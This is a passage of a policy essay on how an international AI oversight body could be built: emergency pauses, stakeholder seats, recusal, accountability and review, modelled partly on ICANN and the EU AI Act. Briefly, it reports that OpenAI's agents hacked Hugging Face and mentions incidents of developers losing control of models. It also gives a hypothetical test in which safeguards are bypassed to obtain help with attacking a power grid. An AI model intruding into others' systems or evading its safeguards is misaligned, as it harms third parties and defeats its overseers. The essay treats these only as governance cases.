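In this example, a false alarm delays the developer by up to three days and may lead governments to take the next alarm less seriously. The main protection is to repeat the test within the 72 hours. The emergency unit should also have to apply written criteria and be barred from issuing another order on the same evidence. Clare Wenham, who studies the WHO's emergency declarations, told Science that governments need to trust that the process is the same each time. Her point also applies to alarms that a committee wrongly dismisses.

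Emergency measures can also last for years. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014, and it was still in force when Tedros declared one over mpox eight years later. Keeping it may have been justified, since polio was still spreading, but a pause meant to last three days needs a firmer limit. The people who impose the pause should not be able to renew it themselves, and each renewal should require new evidence or an unfinished inspection. After two renewals of fourteen days each, or 31 days in total, the body should have to lift the pause or adopt a longer halt under its ordinary rules.

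Leaks are harder to prevent. A notice about a model's hacking skills may describe unfixed software flaws, which any of forty governments could use. The first alert should therefore contain only the type of danger and how to protect against it. Technical details should go to the inspectors, the software's vendor and the operators at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits disclosure. An inspected state may protect confidential information unrelated to the Convention, and the Council may learn the site's location as late as 12 hours before the inspectors are due, according to the verification rules reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

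When briefings are restricted, most governments have to give advice with less information than the host has. The governmental committee could choose a few delegates with security clearance, including some from rival states, to read the full file and tell the others whether the summary is accurate. The body should also agree with the developer and the affected states on when to make the incident public. In the Medicare case, Australian officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

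Secrecy should end on a fixed date, after which the body should publish the order, the votes and the reasons, except for details that would still help an attacker. An independent review should follow, and the body should decide which period the review covers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That period left out the break-in of 26 June and the overloaded server of 4 July, when a warning might still have prevented the attack.

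## Seats and advice for developers, civil society and technical experts

An international AI body depends on people outside government for most of what it knows. In an emergency, the developer reports the danger and technical experts judge how serious it is. Civil society groups may be the first to hear from people harmed by a released model. The body's founders have to decide which of these outsiders may vote, which may only advise, and which must leave the room when a decision affects their own interests.

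### What each group brings and wants

Developers know their models best and hold the logs and test results that everyone else needs. They also want to release models quickly and keep their methods secret. They could capture a body by supplying most of its information and staff. An established developer may even favour strict rules if it can easily afford the paperwork and smaller rivals cannot.

Civil society groups bring evidence of harms that tests miss. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, says that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from those affected by AI. But such groups have causes to promote and donors to satisfy. A few well-funded organisations from rich countries could fill all the seats, and a company could fund groups that share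 its views.

Technical experts can judge whether a test supports a developer's claim. But many need developers' permission to study a model, and some will want to work for a developer later. The pool of experts is also small. Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and is a member of the EU's. One school of thought can therefore easily dominate the pool.

### A vote, formal advice and consultation

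Suppose the board is about to adopt a standard for testing new models, and a children's rights group wants evaluators to check how the models treat minors. If the group has a vote, it can change the result, though one vote in twenty rarely will. If it has a right to give formal advice, the board must answer its argument in writing before deciding. If the board only consults it, the board can ignore its comments.

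International texts tend to blur these differences. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, quoted in Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs* (2026), calls for "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders". A government could claim that an online form meets that commitment. A founding text should therefore specify how each group participates in each type of decision.

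### Votes for employers and workers at the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has given employers and workers votes since 1919. Its Governing Body has 56 voting members: 28 governments, 14 employers and 14 workers. Ten government seats belong permanently to the states of chief industrial importance, which include the United States and China. Other governments elect the remaining 18 for three years, and employers and workers each elect their own members. A simple majority is 29, so even when all the governments vote together, they need at least one vote from employers or workers.

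The ILO's constitution also limits how far governments can control the other groups' delegates. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference, and all four vote independently. The government nominates the employer and worker delegates, but must agree its choices with the country's most representative organisations. The conference can refuse, by two thirds of the votes cast, a delegate whose nomination broke this rule. If a government nominates only one of the two, that delegate may speak but not vote, so leaving one side out doesn't give the other a voting advantage.

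This would be difficult to copy for AI. A trade union can show how representative it is by counting its members, but most groups that work on AI have few members or none. Employers and workers also have opposing interests and watch each other closely, while developers have no natural counterpart.

Giving governments half the seats would also make their advice almost impossible to reject. If states held ten of an AI board's 20 seats and an override required 60 per cent, or 12 votes, the other ten members could never override advice that all the state members defended. The ILO's proportions therefore suit a body in which states decide, but states should hold a smaller share of the seats where they are only supposed to advise.

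### Seats for affected people at the Global Fund

The three civil society members of the Global Fund's board have influence beyond their share of its 20 votes. They can block a motion with the support of only one developing country, because the board votes in two groups.

An AI body could also reserve seats for affected people, but it would have trouble defining them because a dangerous frontier model could harm almost anyone, whereas HIV affects an identifiable group. The nearest equivalents might be one seat for people from countries that host no developer and another for organisations that collect complaints from people harmed by AI systems.

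### Three advisory bodies in the EU

The EU AI Act sets up three advisory bodies. The AI Board is a governmental committee that advises the European Commission. Each member state has one representative, who serves a three-year term that can be renewed once (Article 65). The Advisory Forum brings together companies, academics and civil society. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on those models, attends the AI Board's meetings but has no vote.

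The Scientific Panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An alert needs the support of a simple majority of all the panel's members, or 31 of 60, and must give reasons and relevant facts. It allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from the developer, but does not require it to do any of these.

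The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if a third of its members (20) agree, but the AI Office may refuse. The experts might then have to vote on an alert without the documents that would confirm or dispel their suspicion. An AI body should let its experts demand such documents directly and require a written response to every alert within a fixed number of days.

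The European Commission appointed both the panel and the forum on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), only two months before it began to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel has since nominated a chair and vice-chair. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, and on models that help to improve themselves. The Commission reports the meeting but mentions no qualified alert. Even so, it is promising that 60 experts were called together over a current danger within months of their appointment.

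The Advisory Forum has had a slower start. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later applicants still hadn't heard the result or the date of the first meeting, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The forum first met in June 2026. By then it had missed the chance to advise on guidelines for high-risk systems and on the amendments known as the AI Omnibus, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). In early July it still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure.

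ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, also objects to the forum's composition. Only 36 of the 174 selected members, about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profits. Trade associations can also register as non-profits, so the share of public-interest groups may be even smaller. ECNL has a member on the forum and so has an interest in the forum's influence. Its concern that businesses could dominate the advice still seems fair, especially if the forum votes as one body.

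The forum gives opinions when the AI Board or the Commission requests them, so the bodies it advises choose the questions. An AI body should let its advisers raise issues themselves, as ICANN's governmental committee can. It should also fill the advisory seats before it adopts its first standard. The founding text could set a deadline after which the board may appoint temporary advisers, so that no one can use the nominations to delay the body's work.

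### The dispute over the AI for Good Global Commission

On 2 July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists all 44 founding members.

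| Founding members | Number |
|---|---|
| Leaders of companies and investment firms | 27 |
| Heads of state and ministers | 8 |
| Officials of intergovernmental organisations | 6 |
| Leaders of non-profits | 2 |
| Head of an industry association | 1 |

The companies include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. One of the two non-profits, The B Team, is a group of business leaders, and no member represents a university.

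More than 45 organisations and experts protested within days. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they asked for independent civil society and academic participation in the commission and a regular way to contribute to its work. They also asked the ITU to explain how the commission relates to the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel. They complained that international AI bodies often invite civil society to comment only after setting their priorities.

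The ITU has made no known public reply, but it has changed the commission's website. On 30 June, the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* listed civil society among the groups whose leaders the commission brings together. By 19 August, the commission had removed those words and added that new commissioners would join and broaden its "stakeholder perspectives". The ITU may be planning to meet the first request, or it may simply have corrected a description that didn't fit the membership. In October, KT Press' *Kagame Co-Chairs Global Commission Pushing for AI Benefits to Reach Everyone* (2026) still described the members as political leaders, technology executives and heads of international organisations.

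The commission cannot make rules, so its critics lose less by being left off it than they would by being left off a regulator's board. It also has some advantages for countries that other AI forums neglect. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*, Munga (2026) notes that Africa has the largest contingent of policymakers on it, and hopes that the many companies on the commission will help to finance data centres and training there. Having many executives as members makes sense for raising money. But the commission also plans to examine how much intervention is needed to ensure that companies develop AI responsibly. Executives of those companies should give evidence on that question, but people without a financial interest should write the conclusions.

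### Filling the seats

An official can choose members from an open call for applications, as the European Commission did for the Advisory Forum. The UN Secretary-General chose the leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum in a similar way, according to the Saudi Gazette. This method is quick and makes it easier to balance the membership, but the official can pass over critics. Each constituency can also elect its own members, which protects their independence but favours groups with the staff to campaign.

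It seems best to combine the two. Each constituency would nominate two candidates for every seat, and a small independent committee would choose between them. The committee could reject both only on grounds listed in the founding text, such as an undeclared conflict of interest, and would have to publish its reasons. No state should be able to reject a civil society nominee, since governments would use that power against groups that criticise them at home. Vague selection criteria would create the same risk. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) welcomed the promise of regional balance and declarations of interest in the draft rules for the UN's scientific panel, but warned that the text left too much to discretion.

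Terms of three years, renewable once, would give members time to learn the work without making them permanent. If a third of the seats came up for nomination each year, no single round could replace the whole board.

Regional balance needs a different rule for each group. The EU's Scientific Panel has at most three experts from any country and at least one from each member state. Five civil society seats could go to the UN's five regional groups, one each. Frontier developers are too concentrated in a few countries for regional seats, so a limit of one seat per country would be more realistic. States must also decide which official to send. A former OECD official argues in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee, which coordinates banking supervision, works because its members have roughly the same responsibilities at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, so an AI body may receive a diplomat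 from one state and a telecoms regulator from another.

Poorer groups also need money to take up their seats. The ITU began charging for registration at its 2026 AI summit but let civil society delegations in free, though free entry is little help to groups that cannot afford the flight to Geneva. Governments in the ILO pay for their country's employer and worker delegates to attend its conference, so a hostile government can keep a critic away by refusing to pay. An AI body should pay for travel, preparation and interpretation from its general budget, under a fixed formula that no donor can change for a particular member.

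### Two recusal rules

A developer should not vote on its own model, but its competitors have a conflict of interest as well. They could vote to delay a rival's release, or protect it because they expect the same favour later. All developer members should therefore sit out decisions about a named model or company. A rule could read:

A member has a conflict of interest in a decision about a named model or developer if the member, or an organisation that employs, pays or nominated the member, develops frontier models, invests in the developer or sells it computing power. The member must declare the conflict before the secretariat sends out the papers, and must not be sent any that are confidential. The member may answer the board's questions but must leave before the discussion, cannot vote and is not counted in the total. If the member denies the conflict, the other members decide by simple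 majority whether it exists.

Developer members could still vote on general standards, because their interest in the outcome is the reason they have seats. The exception is a standard that is called general but covers only one or two existing models. The board should treat it as a decision about those models.

The rule should cover past ties too. Members of the EU's panel may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. An AI body could extend this ban to the two years before and after a member's term, though it would lose some of the best-informed candidates.

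For a host state, full silence would be a mistake, because the board needs to know whether it will enforce the decision:

A state hosts a developer if the developer has its headquarters or carried out the model's main training run there. Before the board decides on that developer or model, the host's representative must tell it whether the state can carry out the decision, and may explain the state's position. The representative then leaves, and does not vote or count towards the total. The state must still enforce the decision.

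The definition of a host is deliberately narrow because, if any data centre counted, a developer could disqualify a government that criticises it by renting a few servers in that country. The rule still lets China vote on an American model when the United States cannot, and vice versa. If either country objects, the founders could exclude every state that hosts a frontier developer from decisions about named models.

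On a board with five seats each for states, developers, civil society and experts, these recusals would remove the five developers and the one host state, leaving 14 members. A 60 per cent threshold would then require nine votes, which the ten civil society and expert members could provide without any state. A three-quarters threshold would require 11, including at least one from a state.

### When the advisers disagree

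Suppose the expert panel tests a new model and, in 12 of 40 attempts, gets past its safeguards and obtains useful help with attacking a power grid. The experts tell the board that the model is unsafe. The governmental committee advises release because the model also helps grid operators find weaknesses in their own systems, and the developer agrees.

The founding text could rank the advisers. If governments come first, the board releases the model and the test doesn't affect the decision. If experts come first, the board withholds the model, but the experts have also decided how much risk the public should accept for better defences. Ranking is quick and predictable, but lower-ranked advisers will have little reason to do careful work.

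The rules could instead require the board to give each adviser a reasoned answer. A later reviewer could then see what the board considered, though the board could still decide first and find reasons afterwards. The board also has to consider where each opinion came from. If the government delegates relied on the developer's briefing, their advice adds no new evidence about the safeguards, even though governments and the developer appear to outnumber the experts two to one. Each adviser should therefore state which evidence it examined itself.

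A third method leaves factual findings to the experts. If they found that a model's safeguards failed in 12 of 40 attempts, for example, the board would have to accept that finding but could still decide that the benefits justify a release. Calling the model "unsafe" would not count as a factual finding, because it includes a judgement about acceptable risk. Experts make mistakes, so the board should be able to send a finding back once, with new evidence, and have a separate team repeat the test within fourteen days. Experts who disagree with the majority should publish their reasons.

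The best arrangement is probably to reserve the findings and require the board to give a reasoned answer to everything else. In this case the board might release the model only to grid operators until the developer fixes the safeguards, but it would have to explain why that risk was worth taking.

The voting rules also have a gap, because a higher threshold for certifying a model against governments' advice does not apply when governments want a model released and the experts do not. The text should apply the same three-quarters threshold when a majority of the expert panel warns of a danger, gives evidence and names a test result that would remove its concern. After the recusals above, the four remaining state members would need seven allies to release the model, instead of five. Experts who sit on the board should not belong to the panel, because they would be voting on their own findings.

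### Should unelected groups have equal seats?

If four constituencies each had five seats on a 20-member board, civil society would have as many votes as all governments together. Developers, civil society and technical experts, none of them elected by the public, would hold 15 seats. Their representatives could impose burdens on countries whose citizens could not remove them from the board, and would rely on states to enforce their decisions.

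One reply to this objection is that board members need not represent the public to apply rules that states have made. Judges and central bankers do this in many countries because they have expertise and some distance from politics. The argument is strong for independent experts and fairly strong for civil society groups that can show whom they work with. It is weak for developers, which have expertise but lack that distance, and the board can get their knowledge by questioning them without giving them seats. The more common reply is that many governments are unelected too, and that elected ones answer only to their own citizens. This reply is weaker because it undermines the governments' claim without giving anyone else a better one.

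Developers may still refuse to cooperate with a body where they have no vote, particularly a private one that they join by contract. A few seats might persuade them. A board could have six members each from states, civil society and technical experts, and two from developers. The 14 non-state members could still override governments' advice with 12 votes. In return, governments should set the general rules on acceptable risk and keep a collective power to block new standards, so that the unelected majority applies policy without making it alone.

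## Holding the board and the governments to account

Voting thresholds, recusals and state blocks constrain a board before its decision takes effect, whereas accountability comes afterwards. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met those standards, and impose sanctions if they have not. The people judging also need information about what happened. On this definition, the American president's veto is a check on power, while impeachment is a form of accountability.

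People who accept this definition can still disagree about who should judge. Grant and Keohane distinguish a delegation model, in which those who granted the power judge how it is used, from a participation model, in which those affected by its use do. World Bank officials consider themselves accountable because they answer to the states that empowered them. Campaigners disagree because the bank does not answer to the people its policies affect. An AI board that answered only to its member states would face the same complaint from anyone harmed by a model it had certified.

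A drafter should therefore decide, for each actor, who judges it, for what, and with what sanction.

| Actor | Answers to | For what | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Member states, other constituencies and people its decisions harm | Following the founding text and giving honest reasons | Reversal of a decision, removal of directors |
| Governmental committee | The board and the public | Clear advice backed by evidence | Its advice loses special weight |
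| Member state | Its parliament, its courts and the other members | Its advice, its votes and its enforcement of decisions | Defeat at home, suspension of its vote |
| Secretariat | The board | Accurate papers and inspections | Dismissal |

The sanctions are weakest for powerful states. Grant and Keohane argue that international organisations are in many respects more accountable than these states, because governments supervise them and control their money. The only outside sanctions the United States consistently faces are other governments' judgement and damage to its reputation, and it may be able to ignore both if its own public doesn't mind.

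### The register, the reasons and the votes

A public register of governments' advice and the board's answers, like the ledger that BTW Media suggests for ICANN, mainly corrects neglect of advice and cannot force the board to change anything. It makes unanswered advice visible and prevents governments from later claiming that they advised something else. If a review panel rules against the board, the register should record the ruling beside the original advice.

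Published votes let outsiders see who was responsible for a decision. ICANN must normally post its board's resolutions by the end of the second business day after a meeting. For policies that substantially affect the internet or third parties, the minutes must give the board's reasons, each director's vote and any statement a director wants to publish. These rules make careless decisions harder to defend, though directors can still write their reasons after they have decided.

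When an AI board overrides governments' advice, it should publish a record with at least five entries. For example, a board of 20 might certify a model even though governments had advised it to wait.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The advice and its level of support | Retest the model's hacking skills before certifying it. Consensus advice, with 34 of 40 governments present and two reservations |
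| The board's reasons | A second team had already repeated the first test and found the same result |
| The alternatives considered | A ten-day retest, or release to a few trusted customers, with the reason for rejecting each |
| The vote | 13 for and 6 against, by name. One developer member recused herself because she works for the company. The override needed 12 of 19 votes |
| A date for checking the result | Ninety days after release, new evaluators report whether the model has the skills that governments feared |

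Drafters are most likely to leave out the last entry. Without it, nobody has to find out whether the governments were right, and the board learns nothing for the next dispute. The board should also state in advance which result would show it was wrong.

Decisions that follow governments' advice need a similar record. BTW Media argues that excessive government influence is more likely to go unnoticed when the board accepts advice without question than when it rejects advice and documents the rejection well. It recommends that independent reviewers sample both kinds of decision.

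### Asking the board to reconsider

Reconsideration is the simplest remedy. Anyone materially affected by an action of ICANN's board or staff normally has 30 days to ask the board to review it. They must argue that ICANN contradicted its mission or policies, overlooked important information or relied on false information. An ombudsman usually evaluates the request, a committee of directors makes a recommendation, and the full board decides within 135 days.

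Asking the board to reconsider a decision can correct a factual mistake without lawyers or a hearing. It helps much less when the board knew all the facts and decided badly, because the same directors decide again and may ignore their committee's recommendation.

ICANN has a faster process for urgent requests, but its deadlines allow about two weeks to pass before the board votes. An AI developer challenging a fourteen-day pause would get its answer as the pause expired. An AI body should decide such requests within about five days, and the directors who ordered the pause should not hear them.

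### Independent review

Independent review takes the dispute to people outside the organisation. At ICANN it works as follows.

1. A person or group claims that ICANN's board or staff broke its articles or bylaws and directly caused them harm.
2. ICANN encourages the two sides to negotiate first. A claimant who does not negotiate in good faith and then loses must pay ICANN's reasonable legal costs.
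3. Three panellists hear the case. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the third, normally all from a standing panel of legal experts.
4. The panel examines the facts afresh and tests whether ICANN broke its own rules. It may not replace a reasonable judgement by the board with its own.
5. The panel should issue a written decision within six months. It can declare a breach and recommend that ICANN suspend the decision in the meantime.
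6. The losing side can appeal to the full standing panel within 60 days. If the board rejects the outcome, the claimant can ask a court to enforce it.

As the .AMAZON case showed, the board cannot avoid review by citing governments' advice. But a panel cannot choose the policy, and a claimant that wins may still not get what it wanted. In CircleID, Sophia Bekele, whose own company won the .africa review, writes that the claimant in the .registry case won $235,000 in fees along with its case, but ICANN still refused the domains it had applied for. She adds that the .persiangulf case took eleven years and ended only when someone noticed that the claimant company had ceased to exist in 2018. Bekele is an interested party, but these cases should worry anyone who plans to rely on the six-month target.

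ICANN's requirement that complainants show harm would cause a different problem in an AI body. A developer can show lost sales as soon as the board refuses to certify its model, but someone who fears that a model is dangerous cannot show harm until it happens. Developers could therefore challenge restrictions, while almost nobody could challenge an approval in time. The founding text should let certain groups, such as three member states acting together or a majority of the expert panel, challenge any approval without proving harm.

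### The Empowered Community

ICANN already lets one body, the Empowered Community, bring claims without proving harm. The Community is a Californian nonprofit association with five participants, representing generic domains, country domains, internet addresses, individual users and governments. It can reject budgets and ordinary bylaw amendments, and changes to the most important bylaws need its approval. It can also start an independent review at ICANN's expense or go to court.

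It can remove any director except the president without giving a reason, or all of them at once. Directors agree to this in writing before they take their seats. Removal works against a board that persistently ignores its rules, but it doesn't reverse a decision and can make directors timid. In an AI body, a government could use removal to punish a state member who voted against instructions, so it should need support from at least two other constituencies.

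Governments lose their vote in the Empowered Community when it challenges a board decision that rested on their consensus advice, though they may still give their views. This rule, known as the GAC carve-out, prevents governments from advising the board and then helping to defeat a challenge to the resulting decision. It was also one of the concessions governments made in return for the 60 per cent threshold.

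The carve-out also lowers the voting threshold. A decision that normally needs the support of four of the five participants needs only three, as long as no more than one objects. Otherwise, all four remaining participants would have to agree, and any one of them could protect the board. Governments lose their vote on removing the whole board only if an independent panel has already found that the board broke its rules in carrying out their advice.

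The weakness is that the board itself determines whether governments' advice was a material factor in its decision. A board that wanted governments' support against a challenge could say the advice was not material. An AI body should presume that consensus advice was material whenever the board followed it, unless an independent reviewer decides otherwise.

Governments also need a voting rule for these challenges, because they are not giving advice when they bring one. Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* (2017) reports a suggestion that the committee use a simple majority for this reason. The committee had 21 days to reach a position on its first bylaw amendment and was still working out its procedures. An AI committee should agree on its procedures before the first challenge.

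### Evaluations that the board can postpone

Outside evaluators can find patterns that no single complaint would reveal, such as a board that always gives way to one government. But their reviews come too late to correct an individual decision, and the board can reject their recommendations. ICANN's bylaws require a review of its accountability and transparency at least every five years. A team of up to 21 people from ICANN's different groups conducts the review, and the board must respond to the recommendations within six months and explain why it rejects any of them.

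ICANN records that the board nevertheless deferred the next review in May 2025 while the community discussed how to reform the system. By February 2026 it was consulting on an amendment to suspend the duty to start such reviews, in response to concerns that it was breaking its own bylaws (ICANN, 2026). The board approved the amendment on 3 May, and the Empowered Community could then reject it (Jeffrey, 2026, *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Standard Bylaws Amendment*). An earlier version, ICANN's *Draft of Transition Article To Address Specific Reviews* (2025), would have limited the pause to 24 or 30 months.

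The organisation under review should not control when a review starts, although there may be good reasons to reform the reviews first. In an AI body, reviews should begin automatically on a fixed date, with money set aside in advance.

The governmental committee can avoid outside review even more easily. Outside evaluators periodically examine ICANN's other advisory committees, but the governmental committee arranges its own review. The wider accountability review may look at how the committee works with the board, but the board postponed that review. An AI body should have outsiders check whether governments' advice was clear, whether the evidence behind it was sound and whether host states enforced the board's decisions.

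### What governments answer for at home

Few people in a delegate's home country may know what advice the delegate gives. An official can write the delegate's instructions after talking to the developer, and the minister responsible may never read them. The founding text should require each government to name the ministry responsible for its advice, publish its position and reasons within 30 days, and send them to its parliament, with a confidential annex where necessary.

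A parliament can question the minister, withhold money or demand a different position next time. It can also act beforehand. Danish ministers present their negotiating position on important EU decisions to a parliamentary committee and cannot proceed if a majority opposes it. An AI emergency would leave no time for this, but a parliament could set general limits in advance, such as forbidding the minister to oppose a short pause in a domestic developer's work.

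Grant and Keohane note that in the 1980s environmental groups used domestic politics to pressure the World Bank over its loans for dams. This is less likely to work when a parliament shares its government's interests. Legislators in a country that hosts a frontier developer may want the same lenient advice as the ministry does. The other members can suspend a state's vote and publish its failures to enforce decisions, but a great power may not care.

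In 2005, Grant and Keohane considered the WTO the main exception to powerful states' refusal to accept supervision. That exception has weakened since then, because the United States has left the WTO's appeals body without judges.

National courts rarely review the diplomatic advice governments give, but they may review what a government does to enforce an international decision. In the Kadi case of 2008, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a measure that froze a Saudi businessman's assets because he had been given no opportunity to learn or answer the evidence against him, even though the measure carried out a UN Security Council decision. A court could similarly stop a government from enforcing an AI body's order to halt if the developer never learned the reasons, so too much secrecy could leave the body's decisions unenforced.

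### Suing the body itself

People can sue a private body, just as they can sue any other company or association. ICANN offers review by an independent panel as an alternative to litigation, but courts can enforce the panel's decisions. The disadvantage of court oversight is that a judge in one country could suspend a decision that protects people everywhere. That country's legislature could also change the law that governs the body.

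International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, partly to prevent this. The limits of that immunity vary, as the US Supreme Court showed in Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019). The corporation, the World Bank's lender to private companies, had helped finance a coal-fired power plant in India. Local farmers and fishermen sued it in the United States over damage to their land, air and water. The corporation claimed almost complete immunity under a 1945 American law.

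The court disagreed by seven votes to one, holding that the law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can now sue over certain commercial activities. But the ruling decided only whether immunity was absolute. Lower courts later dismissed the case because the conduct at its centre had taken place in India, not the United States.

This case would change little for an AI body. Ordering a halt looks more like regulation than commerce, so immunity would probably still cover it in American courts. An organisation's founding treaty can also grant broader immunity than the 1945 law. Founders who want immunity should therefore offer a substitute for lawsuits, such as binding review by an independent panel that can award limited compensation. They should also waive immunity for ordinary contracts, such as those with evaluators or landlords.

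### Which evidence to keep secret

Publishing a test of a model's dangerous abilities could teach someone how to use them. But if the board can withhold whatever it calls dangerous, nobody else can tell whether it had good grounds for a halt. ICANN's board can withhold a resolution by a vote of three quarters of the directors present and voting, and must describe the reason in general terms. An AI board would reach such a majority too easily. It is better to list the kinds of evidence the board may withhold and set a separate rule for each.

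| Evidence | Who sees it first | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, the vote and the type of danger | Directors and member states | At once, or when an emergency order ends |
| An unfixed software flaw | Inspectors, the software's vendor and operators at risk | Thirty days after the vendor releases a fix |
| Ways around a model's safeguards | Inspectors, directors and cleared delegates | A summary at once, the rest when the method no longer works |
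| Instructions for making a weapon | Inspectors and cleared experts | Never while they remain dangerous, with a check every two years |
| A developer's training methods | Inspectors | After three years, unless the developer shows that they are still valuable |
| A government's intelligence | Cleared directors | When that government agrees, with a check every two years |

The periods are only suggestions, but each category needs an end date or a regular check. The developer should always receive at least a summary of the evidence against it, so that it can respond.

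An independent reviewer with security clearance should see everything in the table and be able to order publication when the reasons for secrecy no longer apply. ICANN's ombudsman has access to the records needed to evaluate a complaint, but the board appoints the ombudsman for two years and decides on renewal. An AI body's reviewer would be more independent with a single six-year term and approval from every constituency.

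Intelligence is the hardest category, because a government may refuse to show it to any reviewer. The board could still rely on it for a pause of a few days. For a longer halt, the board should need evidence that the reviewer has seen, even if this means losing a useful source. Otherwise a government could stop a foreign competitor with a claim that nobody can check.

### Does review slow safety decisions?

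Review need not delay a decision if the decision stays in force while the panel considers it. But if the panel can suspend decisions during review, a developer could ask it to lift a halt temporarily and finish its training run before the panel rules.

ICANN's test for temporary relief is a useful safeguard. A claimant must show that it faces harm no later remedy could repair, that it is likely to win or has raised sufficiently serious questions, and that the balance of hardship clearly favours it. A developer under a halt loses mostly time and money. Even if no compensation could restore its lead over a rival, that hardship is small beside a credible danger to the public. Someone challenging a certification has a stronger case, because a release may be irreversible. The test would therefore leave most halts in force and suspend some risky approvals.

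Review can still slow the board indirectly. Directors who expect a hearing may wait for more evidence or spend hours writing their reasons, and a rich developer can afford to challenge every decision. The founding text should protect directors from personal liability for decisions they make in good faith. For an emergency order, a one-page statement of reasons should be enough at first, with the full record due within a week. The panel should be able to dismiss hopeless claims quickly and order anyone who brings one in bad faith to pay the costs.

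The panel also needs a deadline for ruling, perhaps thirty days for a challenge to a long halt. If it misses the deadline, the halt should stay in force until the panel rules or the order expires, and the panel should publish the reason for the delay.
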